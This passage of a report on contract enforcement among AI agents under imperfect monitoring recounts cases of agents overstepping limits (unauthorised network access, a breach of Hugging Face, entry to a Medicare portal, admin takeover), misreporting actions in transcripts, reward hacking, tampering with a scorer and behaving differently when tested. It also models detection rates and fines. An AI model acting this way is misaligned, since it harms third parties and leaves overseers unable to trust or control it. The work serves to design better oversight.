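An enforcer who works for neither party would also need access to the agents' records, and the contract would have to grant it. Outside investigators had similar access when they examined the July incident. OpenAI gave them the raw reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs but let them publish only 30 excerpts, to protect its intellectual property.

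### Messages and actions outside the agreed channel

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operator intended. Neither involved a formal contract, but both show how long such conduct can go unnoticed.

The first was the July incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it believed to be isolated, and it meant to keep the agents apart from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

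OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp how much the communication mattered.
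- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in.
- On 19 July, OpenAI received a further alert, and the next day it connected its own agents with the break-in.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the attack, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. This monitor would have scored well on a detection rate that counts only alerts. For a contract, a breach should count as detected only if the alert reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act on it.

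OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. The estimate suggests that the evidence was readable at the time, but it does not establish how often the monitor would catch other attacks.

In the second incident, in June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files it had no permission to read. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the access to 18 June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review. OpenAI emailed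 the responsible agency on 10 September. The company says it found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
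| OpenAI knew of its agents' part | 20 July | by 12 August |
| Delay | 9 days from the first access | up to about 8 weeks |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face noticed an intruder | OpenAI, in a retrospective review |

In one case the party that suffered the breach noticed it first, and in the other the agents' operator did, so a contract that relied on only one side's logs would have worked badly in one of them. In the Medicare case, the operator then took another four weeks to tell the agency. If a contract had covered that access and required a deposit to pay any fine, the enforcer would have had to hold the deposit for at least 12 weeks.

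### Estimating *p* and *q*

A designer estimates *q* by running the monitor on work known to comply, and *p* by planting deviations and counting how many it flags. The planted cases should look like ordinary work and reach the monitor mixed in with it. Each kind of deviation needs its own *p*.

Small tests leave wide margins of error. If a monitor flags 45 of 50 planted deviations, the best estimate of *p* is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. If it flags none of 300 compliant tasks, *q* could still be as high as 1%.

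Both figures apply only to conduct that reaches the record, and some conduct may not. METR's investigators had a copy of the agents' message board and separate transcripts of what each agent did. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many of the transcripts had small gaps, so they captured only a bit over 90% of board activity.

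The overall probability of detection, *p*, is the share of deviations that the record contains multiplied by the share of those that the monitor recognises. If both are 90%, *p* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It will be lower if the agent deviates more often where the record has gaps, as an agent with something to hide would prefer to do.

Agents may also falsify the record. An automated search by METR found roughly 7% of the transcripts misreported the agent's actions in some places. The investigators found several cases the search had missed, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may concern different records or attempts, but either way, a designer should prefer a record that the monitored agent cannot write to.

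Comparing the monitor's flags with breaches that people found by other means gives an estimate of *p*. If human reviewers independently find 20 breaches and the monitor had flagged 14 of them, *p* is about 0.7. This method uses real deviations instead of those the designer thought to plant, but breaches that people find easily may also be easier for the monitor to detect.

### What one flag is worth

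Even a good monitor can produce mostly false accusations when deviations are rare. Suppose that agents deviate on 1% of 10,000 tasks, and the monitor has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant tasks | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. In general, if *d* is the share of tasks on which agents deviate, the share of correct flags is *dp* ÷ [*dp* + (1 − *d*)*q*].

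Raising *p* to 1 would hardly help, because it would add only ten correct flags. Lowering *q* to 0.9% would help much more, making about half the flags correct. The share also depends on how often agents deviate. If they deviated on 20% of tasks, about 82% of the original monitor's flags would be correct, but if they deviated on 0.1%, less than 2% would be. A contract that deters most breaches therefore makes each remaining flag less likely to be correct, and an agent deciding whether to sign will consider this along with the size of the fine.

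Designers plant deviations instead of searching for missed ones because misses are rare. In the same table, only one unflagged task in about 940 contains a deviation, so an inspector would have to examine hundreds to find one.

A designer who knows *p* and *q* can also use the share flagged to estimate how often agents deviate, since *d* = (share flagged − *q*) ÷ (*p* − *q*). Here, that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.01, the correct 1%. But a small error in *q* makes the estimate very inaccurate. If the designer believed *q* was 0.055, the estimate would drop to 0.4%.

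### Agents that adapt

A test set measures *p* for the deviations its makers chose, but an agent under contract chooses its own. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of each of three kinds of deviation and 30% of a fourth. If the test contains equal numbers of all four, the measured *p* is 79%. If all four are equally profitable, an agent that knows the monitor's weakness will use only the fourth, and *p* falls to 30%.

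The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training rewards whatever the grader fails to catch. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, had instead gained access to the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, which reinforced the behaviour. This general kind of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face incident. Similarly, agents that learn under a contract with an imperfect monitor will tend to drop the deviations that get them fined and keep those that don't.

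Agents also respond to the checks they expect. METR found that within hours, the agents in the July incident had a way to produce valid answers without doing their tasks. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained this way, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Instead of complying, many spent days trying to deceive the scorer or tamper with the evidence. An announced check can therefore shift agents' effort from breaking the agreement to corrupting the record.

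Tests can also fail if the party being tested recognises them. A provider could serve the genuine model whenever a question looks like an audit, and Cai and colleagues warn that this defeats any method built on known questions. An agent might likewise behave well only when it believes that someone is testing it. OpenAI's findings on the July incident include a later experiment in which the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell by a factor of up to 100 or more when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A deviation rate measured in one setting can therefore be badly wrong in another. The experiment does not show that the models recognised a test, because it changed their instructions as well as their surroundings.

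A designer can reduce these errors by drawing audit questions from ordinary work and replacing them often. Some tests should use an opponent that knows how the monitor works and earns a reward for evading it. The results go out of date when an agent's owner changes its model, as the decline from Sol to Astra shows. The safest value of *p* to use in the contract is the lowest one measured among the deviations that would still be profitable, because a selfish agent has most reason to choose that deviation. If that deviation leaves no trace in the answers or logs, better statistics will not help, and the designer needs a new record, such as a hardware attestation of which model ran.

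## Setting the penalty when detection is imperfect

A fine deters an agent only if agents that break the contract pay it more often than agents that keep it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma contract from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, a defector always paid 1.5 and a cooperator never paid. Suppose instead that a monitor checks each agent separately, with detection rate *p* and false-alarm rate *q*, and that a flagged agent pays *F* to the other.

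### The smallest fine that works

On average, A pays *pF* if it defects and *qF* if it cooperates. The fines that A receives depend only on how often the monitor flags B, which A's own choice doesn't affect. Defecting therefore costs A an extra *F*(*p* − *q*) in fines and gains it 1, whatever B does. Cooperation is dominant only if

F × (p − q) > 1.

If the gain from deviating is *g* instead of 1, the fine must exceed *g* ÷ (*p* − *q*). The last column below gives the average amount a compliant agent pays in wrongful fines.

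| Detection rate *p* | False-alarm rate *q* | *F* must exceed | Average wrongful fine, *qF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | no fine is enough | – |

The original fine of 1.5 no longer deters defection once *p* − *q* falls below two thirds. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.05, a defector expects to pay only 0.825 more in fines than a cooperator, so it still comes out 0.175 ahead.

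Measurement errors matter most when the monitor is poor. If *q* is really 0.06 instead of 0.05, the minimum fine barely changes at *p* = 0.6, but at *p* = 0.1 it rises from 20 to 25. A designer should therefore calculate the fine from the low end of the estimate for *p* and the high end for *q*.

### Who bears the cost of false alarms

When both agents comply, each pays *qF* on average and receives *qF* from the other. Even with a fine of 20, each agent expects to pay 1 and receive 1, so its expected payoff is still −1, as it would be under perfect detection. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payoff, would still sign the contract.

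The payments no longer cancel if the monitor misjudges one agent more often than the other. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 for both agents, but *q* is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B, perhaps because A does unusual work that is harder to monitor accurately. A common fine must exceed 10 to deter A. At that level, A pays 2 on average and receives 0.5. Its net loss of 1.5 exceeds the 1 it gains from cooperation, so A should refuse to sign. B gains the same 1.5, so an opening payment from B to A can fix this if the agents know about the difference beforehand.

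The payments also fail to cancel if the fines go to an outsider, such as the platform. Each agent that complies then loses *qF*, which at the minimum fine equals

g ÷ (p/q − 1).

The loss, as a share of the gain that the fine has to outweigh, depends only on the ratio *p*/*q*, which is how many times likelier a flag is after a breach than after compliance. When the ratio is 12, the loss is about 9% of the gain. When the ratio is 2, the loss equals the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this loss is 1, so the agents gain nothing by signing.

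### Rare detection and severe penalties

The economist Gary Becker made the standard argument for large fines in 1968. In his account, as summarised in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a rational offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection (*p*) and the severity of the punishment (here a fine, *F*). If there are no false alarms, the fine deters misconduct when *pF* exceeds the gain, so a designer can make up for halving *p* by doubling *F*. Because detection costs money and a fine only transfers it, the cheapest policy seems to be a small chance of a very large fine.

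A larger fine can make up for a low *p*, but when false alarms are possible, compliant agents pay much more in wrongful fines if checks are unreliable than if they are infrequent. Suppose a good monitor, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.05, examines a random tenth of the tasks. Both rates fall by a factor of ten and the minimum fine rises to 18.2, but a compliant agent still pays only 0.09 on average. A poor monitor that examines every task, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05, catches more breaches and needs a similar fine, but a compliant agent pays 1 on average.

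The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that if very bad results are strong enough evidence of shirking, a principal that severely punishes only those results can come as close as it likes to the outcome it would get by observing the agent's effort directly.

For example, suppose the score for an agent's work follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 if the agent complies and −1 if it shirks. Shirking increases the agent's payoff by 1.

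| Fine any score below | *q* | *p* | *p*/*q* | *F* must exceed | Average wrongful fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 47 | 0.06 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 | 759 | 0.02 |

As the threshold drops, agents that comply lose less on average, but the fine soon becomes enormous. This approach also requires the ratio to keep rising as results get worse, which it doesn't always do. In the earlier example of moderate and full work, the ratio never exceeds three, so a compliant agent's average loss from fines can't fall below half of what it would gain by shirking.

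The designer must also know how often very bad results happen to agents that comply. Confirming that *q* is as low as 0.003% would take about 100,000 compliant tasks without a flag. If a server failure gives any agent a score below −4 once in a thousand tasks, the minimum fine hardly changes, but the average wrongful fine rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.8.

Judging many tasks together is a more practical way to raise the ratio. For the agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks with full effort and 85% with less, fining each failure gives a ratio of 1.5, and wrongful fines average twice what the agent could save by reducing its effort. A test on 250 tasks with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05 has a ratio of 16, which reduces average wrongful fines to a fifteenth of the possible saving.

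A fine that deters an agent from cutting corners on every task may not stop it from doing so on half of them. If cutting corners saves one unit per task, the fine must be about 333 units to deter the agent from doing it on every task. An agent that cuts corners on half the tasks, or 125, saves 125 units, but the test flags it only about 38% of the time, which raises its expected fines by about 110 units. The fine would have to be two to three times as large to make cutting corners unprofitable on any number of tasks.

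### When the agent cannot pay

*Limited liability* caps what an agent can be made to pay, often at zero. If the cap is *K*, fines can deter only breaches that gain the agent *K*(*p* − *q*) or less.

Suppose a customer pays 100 for a job, and the provider can save 30 by secretly using a cheaper model. If the customer can withhold only the fee, the provider can lose at most 100. With a 0.6 chance that cheating is detected (*p*) and a 0.05 chance that honest work is wrongly flagged (*q*), cheating costs the provider an extra 55 on average, which is more than the 30 it saves. If *p* is only 0.1, cheating costs an extra 5 on average, and the penalty would have to be 600 to deter it.

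A provider with nothing to lose might still respond to a bonus paid only if the monitor raises no flag. A bonus of 600 deters as well as a fine of 600. But the customer would have to pay the bonus to an honest provider 95% of the time, spending 570 on average to prevent a breach that saves the provider 30.

A larger fine can also lower *p*. An auditor that must spend resources on audits has less reason to carry them out once agents mostly comply. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, the equilibrium audit probability is the agent's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward for passing and its punishment for failing. Doubling the gap therefore halves the audit probability, which cancels the extra deterrence. A designer who raises the fine has to make sure monitoring stays at the level used to calculate the fine.

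### Risk-averse owners

With *q* = 0.05 and a fine of 20, two agents that comply usually owe each other nothing, but each has a 4.75% chance of losing 20 and the same chance of gaining 20. Suppose an agent's owner would pay 0.05 to avoid an even bet of winning or losing 1, and dislikes risk equally at every level of wealth. The owner would then consider the contract's risk as bad as a certain loss of about 2.3, more than twice what cooperation is worth. With a fine of 1.82, the equivalent loss is about 0.016.

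An owner that runs thousands of agents can largely ignore the risk from false alarms if they occur independently, because gains and losses average out, but a small firm with one contract cannot. Averaging doesn't help the large owner if a fault in the monitor flags all its agents at once. However, if the same fault flags both parties to a contract, their fines cancel exactly.

### Incentives to cause false flags

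Paying A's fine to B gives B a reason to get A flagged. B might send A damaged files, delay information A needs, or report a breach that never happened. Raising A's false-alarm rate by one percentage point is worth 0.02 to B when the fine is 1.82 and 0.2 when it is 20. If this tampering raises *q* without raising *p*, it also weakens the deterrent. Raising the fine again to compensate makes tampering even more profitable.

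Sending the fines to an outsider removes B's motive to seek flags, but the outsider may then have the same motive, and agents that comply bear the full cost of false alarms. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which others can rerun an operator's AI computation and dispute the result. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger and the verifiers share the operator's confiscated deposit, so the verifiers who vote on the dispute can profit from finding against the operator. The design limits this risk by requiring a supermajority, such as two thirds, and by having verifiers check only whether the outputs match byte for byte.

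Another remedy is to make accusations costly. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a challenger puts up its own money to trigger verification. The protocol penalises incorrect agents, rewards correct challengers, and can penalise mistaken verifiers.

A challenger loses a stake *C* if verification rejects the accusation. If verification upholds true accusations with probability *p* and false ones with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*, then *C* must exceed *qF* ÷ (1 − *q*) to make false accusations unprofitable and be less than *pF* ÷ (1 − *p*) to keep true ones worthwhile. With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.05 and a fine of 1.82, any stake between about 0.1 and 2.7 works. With *p* = 0.1, the same *q* and a fine of 20, the stake must be between about 1.05 and 2.22, so the upper limit is only about twice the lower one, compared with nearly 30 times in the first case.

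### Whether a fine on the owner changes the agent's conduct

In the formal-contracting model, a fine reduces the reward that the agent maximises. A fine taken from the bank account of a language model's owner affects the model's behaviour only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid such losses.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this by giving twelve language models the job of a cost-conscious purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost the firm $2,400 more. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. The enforcement conditions included no stated fine, an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, and a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine.

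When the rule was a direct command with no stated fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine reduced compliance in seven models and left five at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48%. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for one combination is about 20 percentage points wide.

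Okamoto and her co-authors compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated it as a price. A simpler explanation is that a model that sees no stated penalty may assume that breaking the law has serious consequences, and learning that the fine is small and unlikely corrects that assumption. Either way, an inadequate fine can be worse than none, and the researchers advise leaving the figures out of the instructions for models that respond this way.

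A large fine did not always ensure compliance. Gemini returned to 100% compliance when the large fine was likely and the rule was a command, but it complied only 18% of the time under the same fine when the instructions described certification as optional. Deadlines had an even stronger effect. With neutral wording, a small fine and no extra instruction to obey the law, every model's compliance fell to 9% or below when the user said the purchase was urgent.

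Other simulations also give mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime fell as agents learned of more severe punishments, and disappeared in all three scenarios when serious consequences were likely. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a game where players contribute tokens. Making punishment available raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size tested. Some of the models' zero contributions may have been answers that the software failed to read.

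These agents only read about penalties or had the chance to punish one another. Training can make an agent respond to punishment it experiences. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a language model learned to be deterred by training against an opponent that answered each move in kind. But *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training penalizes only the violations that someone notices. An agent that always complies would then earn the same reward as one that complies only where it is monitored.

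The deterrence condition therefore assumes that the agent can't predict which tasks the monitor will check. If it can, *p* is zero for the unchecked tasks, and no fine will deter the agent from breaching on them.

### Deposits, escrow, insurance and owner liability

A deposit raises the cap on fines by putting money within the enforcer's reach before work begins. Several proposed AI markets require a deposit, usually called a *stake*, and refer to confiscating some or all of it as *slashing*. *AgentCity* (2026) bases the minimum stake on detection probabilities that vary with the type of attack and the level of checking, and accounts for possible collusion between agents. By default, an agent whose fault aborts a mission loses its whole stake. *AME* (2026), a scheme for paying contributors to generative AI, simulates the trade-off between audit frequency and stake size, and recommends a large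 stake with audits only 10% of the time.

Confiscating the whole deposit strongly deters cheating but makes false alarms expensive. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), which studies operators that run AI models for others, found that full confiscation left every strategic cheat with a net loss of 84% to 87%, but each false alarm destroyed an honest operator's entire stake. Existing systems therefore confiscate only part of the stake, which lowers *F* and so reduces the largest gain they can deter.

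The deposit also ties up money. In the 100-unit job example, a monitor with *p* = 0.1 would require a deposit of 500 on top of the fee. If the enforcer holds it for 12 weeks, as the Medicare incident suggests it might have to, and capital costs 10% a year, the deposit costs the provider about 11.5 per job. A provider that earns 10 from an honest job would then lose money on it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) identifies the same danger in AI agent markets, where very high stakes could be self-defeating if the collateral cost more than the fee for honest work, because honest operation would become less attractive. The paper leaves this case to future work.

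In *escrow*, a third party holds the customer's payment and releases it after the checks. This costs the provider less, because it has to wait for its money but doesn't need to raise any. The provider can lose at most the price of the job, so escrow suits contracts where that price is large compared with the saving from cheating and the monitor is fairly good.

Insurance does more to compensate the victim than to deter the agent. A policy that covers every fine leaves the agent with nothing to lose by cheating. If the insurer covers a share *s*, the agent bears only (1 − *s*)*F*, which must satisfy the deterrence condition. The insurer can't cover only wrongful fines, because if it could identify them, it could also inform the enforcer. It can restore some deterrence by raising the premium after each flag, which in effect collects the fine from future earnings. This works only if a flagged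 agent can't escape its record by restarting under another name, so the policy has to be tied to the owner.

Making the owner liable raises the cap on the penalty from the agent's balance to the owner's total assets. But the enforcer must be able to identify the owner, who may have put the agent in a company with few assets, so some contracts will also need a deposit. The results from Okamoto and colleagues show that the agent may not respond to its owner's liability, but the owner can respond by choosing a different model. Across their combinations of wording and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of training predicted a model's compliance rate. An owner that expects to pay the fines therefore has a reason to test its model before deploying it.

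### Experiments with imperfect detection

No published experiment appears to train agents under formal contracts with a monitor that both misses breaches and raises false alarms. Some experiments have part of this arrangement. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), trained agents can punish only other agents within their range of observation, so they miss some defections, but they have no contract.

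Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one to write code and the other to check it. The checker can miss errors and reject correct work, and the training adjusts both models' rewards as their behaviour changes. The method cut false claims of a correct solution by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The experiment shows that training can work with a fallible checker, but because the designer sets all the rewards, it doesn't show that selfish agents would agree to such terms.

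*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of penalties based on noisy evidence. Language models acted as competing merchants and wrote product listings. The platform couldn't check whether the listings were true, so it relied only on complaints. Only some misled buyers complained, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Complaints lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales.

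A strong penalty proportional to complaints left honest merchants with 91% of their sales. The team's own rule ignores complaints up to a threshold slightly above the usual false-complaint rate, and honest merchants kept all their sales. Above the threshold, the rule penalises highly rated merchants more per complaint, because buyers scrutinise them less and so complain less often when misled.

The threshold lets a careful merchant make some false claims without penalty. If the threshold is 50% above the false-complaint rate, the merchant can keep its share of false claims at 0.5*q* ÷ (*p* − *q*). With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.05, that is 4.5% of the attributes it adds. If *p* falls to 0.1, the share rises to 50%. Yang and colleagues found that deterrence collapsed when the detection rate came close to the threshold, because complaints then gave almost no information about who had lied.

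Even when the penalty reduced merchants' sales, it barely changed what they wrote. They became more honest only when the software added a note, after each fall in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. When a version of the note stayed in place after the first fall, the share of false claims dropped by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 without retraining them, so newer or specially trained agents may connect a penalty with its cause without help. A designer should test whether they do before relying on the fine, because the deterrence condition assumes that the agent makes this connection.

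## Assigning blame when only the joint result is visible

The deterrence condition *F*(*p* − *q*) > *g* assumes that the monitor flags agents individually. But often the monitor can see only their joint output. If five agents write a report and the client rejects it, the rejection counts against the whole group, and the designer has to decide which agents to penalize.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes groups that divide everything they produce among their members, when the division can depend only on the total. It shows that in a broad class of cases, no way of dividing the output leads every member to put in the efficient amount of effort.

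### Why the shares do not add up

The basic argument has four steps.

1. **Efficient effort.** The group's surplus is the value of its output minus everyone's effort costs. It is largest when one more unit of any agent's effort would add exactly as much to output as it costs that agent.
2. **Chosen effort.** Suppose agent *i* receives a fraction *s_i* of each extra unit of output. It stops working harder when *s_i* times the extra output equals its extra cost.
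3. **Comparison.** The chosen effort is efficient only if *s_i* = 1, so each agent must receive the full value of whatever it adds.
4. **Budget.** The fractions must sum to 1, because the group has only one extra unit to divide. Efficiency requires them to sum to *n*, the number of agents.

Suppose two agents' output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *a* costs *a*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2 at a cost of 0.5 per agent and leaves a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each puts in only 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75. Ten agents splitting equally would each put in 0.1 and achieve 19% of the possible surplus.

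*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) calls this short argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, whereas a contract could cut everyone's pay sharply whenever output fell below 2. The paper's full proof shows that such a contract fails too. If one agent lowers its effort to 0.9, it saves 0.095 and output falls to 1.9. The enforcer doesn't know which agent slacked, so to deter both, the contract must cut each agent's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. But the group has only 0.1 less to share, so at least one agent would lose less than it saves by slacking.

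### The same sum for formal contracts

Agents under a formal contract may have separate rewards instead of a shared output, but their transfers still sum to zero. Suppose agent *i* gains *g_i* by deviating, and the enforcer sees the same bad result whichever agent deviates. Deterring agent *i* requires

(its transfer after the good result) − (its transfer after the bad result) ≥ g_i.

Summing this inequality over all agents gives 0 on the left, because the transfers sum to zero after either result. The contract can therefore deter everyone only if 0 ≥ g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n, which is false if every agent gains by deviating. In the river with a single pool, each agent gains 1 by shirking, so the condition would be 0 ≥ 2.

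The size of the fine never appears in that sum, so a larger fine doesn't help. Deposits don't help either, and *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) rejects them because nobody can tell whose to keep. Noise in the result doesn't change the conclusion if each agent's deviation shifts the probabilities in the same way, because the same sum then applies to average transfers.

Some groups avoid the problem even though the enforcer sees only their total output. *Efficient and Nearly-Efficient Partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1993) gives the exact condition for full efficiency when output has no random element, and shows that most groups with a finite number of possible actions meet it. One reason is that different agents' deviations usually change the output by different amounts. If A's waste weighed 2 kilograms and B's weighed 3, the weight of waste in the pool would show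 who had shirked.

Groups whose output depends on the smallest contribution can also be efficient. Suppose output is twice the smaller of two efforts, and both agents start at an effort of 1. If one cuts its effort to 0.9, output falls by 0.2, so with an equal split that agent loses 0.1 and saves only 0.095. Equal sharing can therefore sustain efficient effort, but both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can raise output alone.

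Legros shows that partners can almost eliminate the problem in many other cases if they accept a small loss of efficiency. In the earlier example, where output is the sum of the efforts, A could do nothing on a random 1% of jobs. If B always puts in 1, output never falls below 1, so a lower output means that B put in too little, and B pays A a fine. When output is at least 1, A's pay exactly covers its effort cost, so A has no reason to depart from the plan, and B keeps the rest. The surplus averages 0.995, but the fine must exceed about 24 to deter B, because B has only a 1% chance of being fined if it puts in less than 1.

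### An outsider who takes the money

Holmstrom's solution is to stop balancing the budget, which gives a role to an outside principal, even one that does no work. In Border's version, each agent receives a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With two agents and an output of 2, the bonus could be 0.9 each. An agent that complies keeps 0.4 after its effort cost, while one that does less gets nothing and still bears the cost of any effort it made. The outsider keeps 0.2 if the group succeeds and the entire output if it fails.

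In the single-pool river, the outsider could charge each agent 1.5 for every unit of waste left in the water. Each agent then does 0.5 better by cleaning, whatever the other agent does, and neither pays the charge if both comply.

The outsider in the bonus example gains more when the agents fail than when they succeed, so it might secretly pay one agent a bribe of 1 to lower its effort to 0.9. Output would be 1.9, and the outsider would keep 0.9 after the bribe instead of 0.2. The bribed agent would end up with about 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the other agent would lose its bonus despite having done its work.

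The designer can remove this motive by sending the money to someone with no influence over the work, such as the charity Legros mentions. But once the group has failed, all its members would rather divide the money than give it away, and Legros doubts that partners would give up their claim to it. The enforcer must therefore refuse to let them change the contract afterwards, even if they all agree.

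Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018), in *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, study a principal that fixes its total wage bill in advance. Such a principal gains nothing by declaring that the work failed. However, because the agents' payments sum to a constant, the principal can no longer deter them all by cutting everyone's pay, and again needs evidence that distinguishes between them.

Owners who dislike risk may not need an outsider. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. With two agents, the enforcer could toss a coin and make the loser pay the winner. A risk-neutral agent would ignore this threat because it loses nothing on average. But an owner with the risk aversion assumed in the previous section would consider an even chance of winning or losing 4.6 slightly worse than a certain loss of 1, which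 is enough to deter shirking in the single-pool river. Rasmusen found that massacre contracts achieve efficiency in a wider range of cases than any other balanced contract. They would do little to deter a large owner, because such risks average out across its many contracts.

Group fines also become less effective as groups grow. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only their joint output. For example, suppose each agent's contribution has a standard deviation of 1, and shirking lowers it by 1 and saves the agent 1. An outsider fines everyone when the total falls in the lowest 5% of results expected if all the agents comply.

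| Agents in the group | Chance of a fine if one shirks | Fine per agent must exceed | Average wrongful fine per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 13 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 90 | 4.5 |

In the group of 100, one agent's shirking barely changes the chance of a fine. Signing the contract makes sense only if cooperation is worth more to each agent than the 4.5 in wrongful fines.

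### Signals that point to one agent

A balanced contract can work if the joint result gives some evidence of who deviated. *Efficiency in partnerships* (Legros and Matsushima, 1991) gives the exact condition for efficiency when output is partly random. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin used a related condition, *pairwise identifiability*. For two agents with one possible deviation each, it requires that their deviations change the probabilities of the results in different proportions.

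Suppose A collects the facts for a report and B writes it. The client accepts the report, rejects it for factual errors or rejects it for poor writing. Shirking saves either agent 1. In this case, the enforcer can assign blame:

| | Accepted | Factual errors | Poor writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| A shirks | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B shirks | 50% | 10% | 40% |

A should pay B when the client finds factual errors, and B should pay A when the writing is poor. Shirking raises an agent's chance of paying by 30 percentage points, so any fine above about 3.3 deters both from shirking. When both comply, the fines they wrongly pay each other cancel out on average.

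With the following probabilities, the enforcer can't assign blame:

| | Accepted | Factual errors | Poor writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| A shirks | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B shirks | 60% | 20% | 20% |

B's shirking changes every column by two thirds as much as A's. Any balanced contract that costs A an average of 3 for shirking will therefore pay B an average of 2 for shirking. Collecting more data doesn't help the client tell which agent is shirking. If the client accepts 60% of reports, B may be shirking every time or A may be shirking on two thirds of all reports, and the other columns would be the same in both cases.

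Pairwise identifiability doesn't guarantee that a contract is affordable. If A's shirking led to factual errors 26% of the time and poor writing 24% of the time, with the percentages reversed for B, the two agents' shirking would be distinguishable. But shirking would raise an agent's chance of paying the fine by only 2 percentage points more than its chance of receiving it, so the fine would have to exceed 50.

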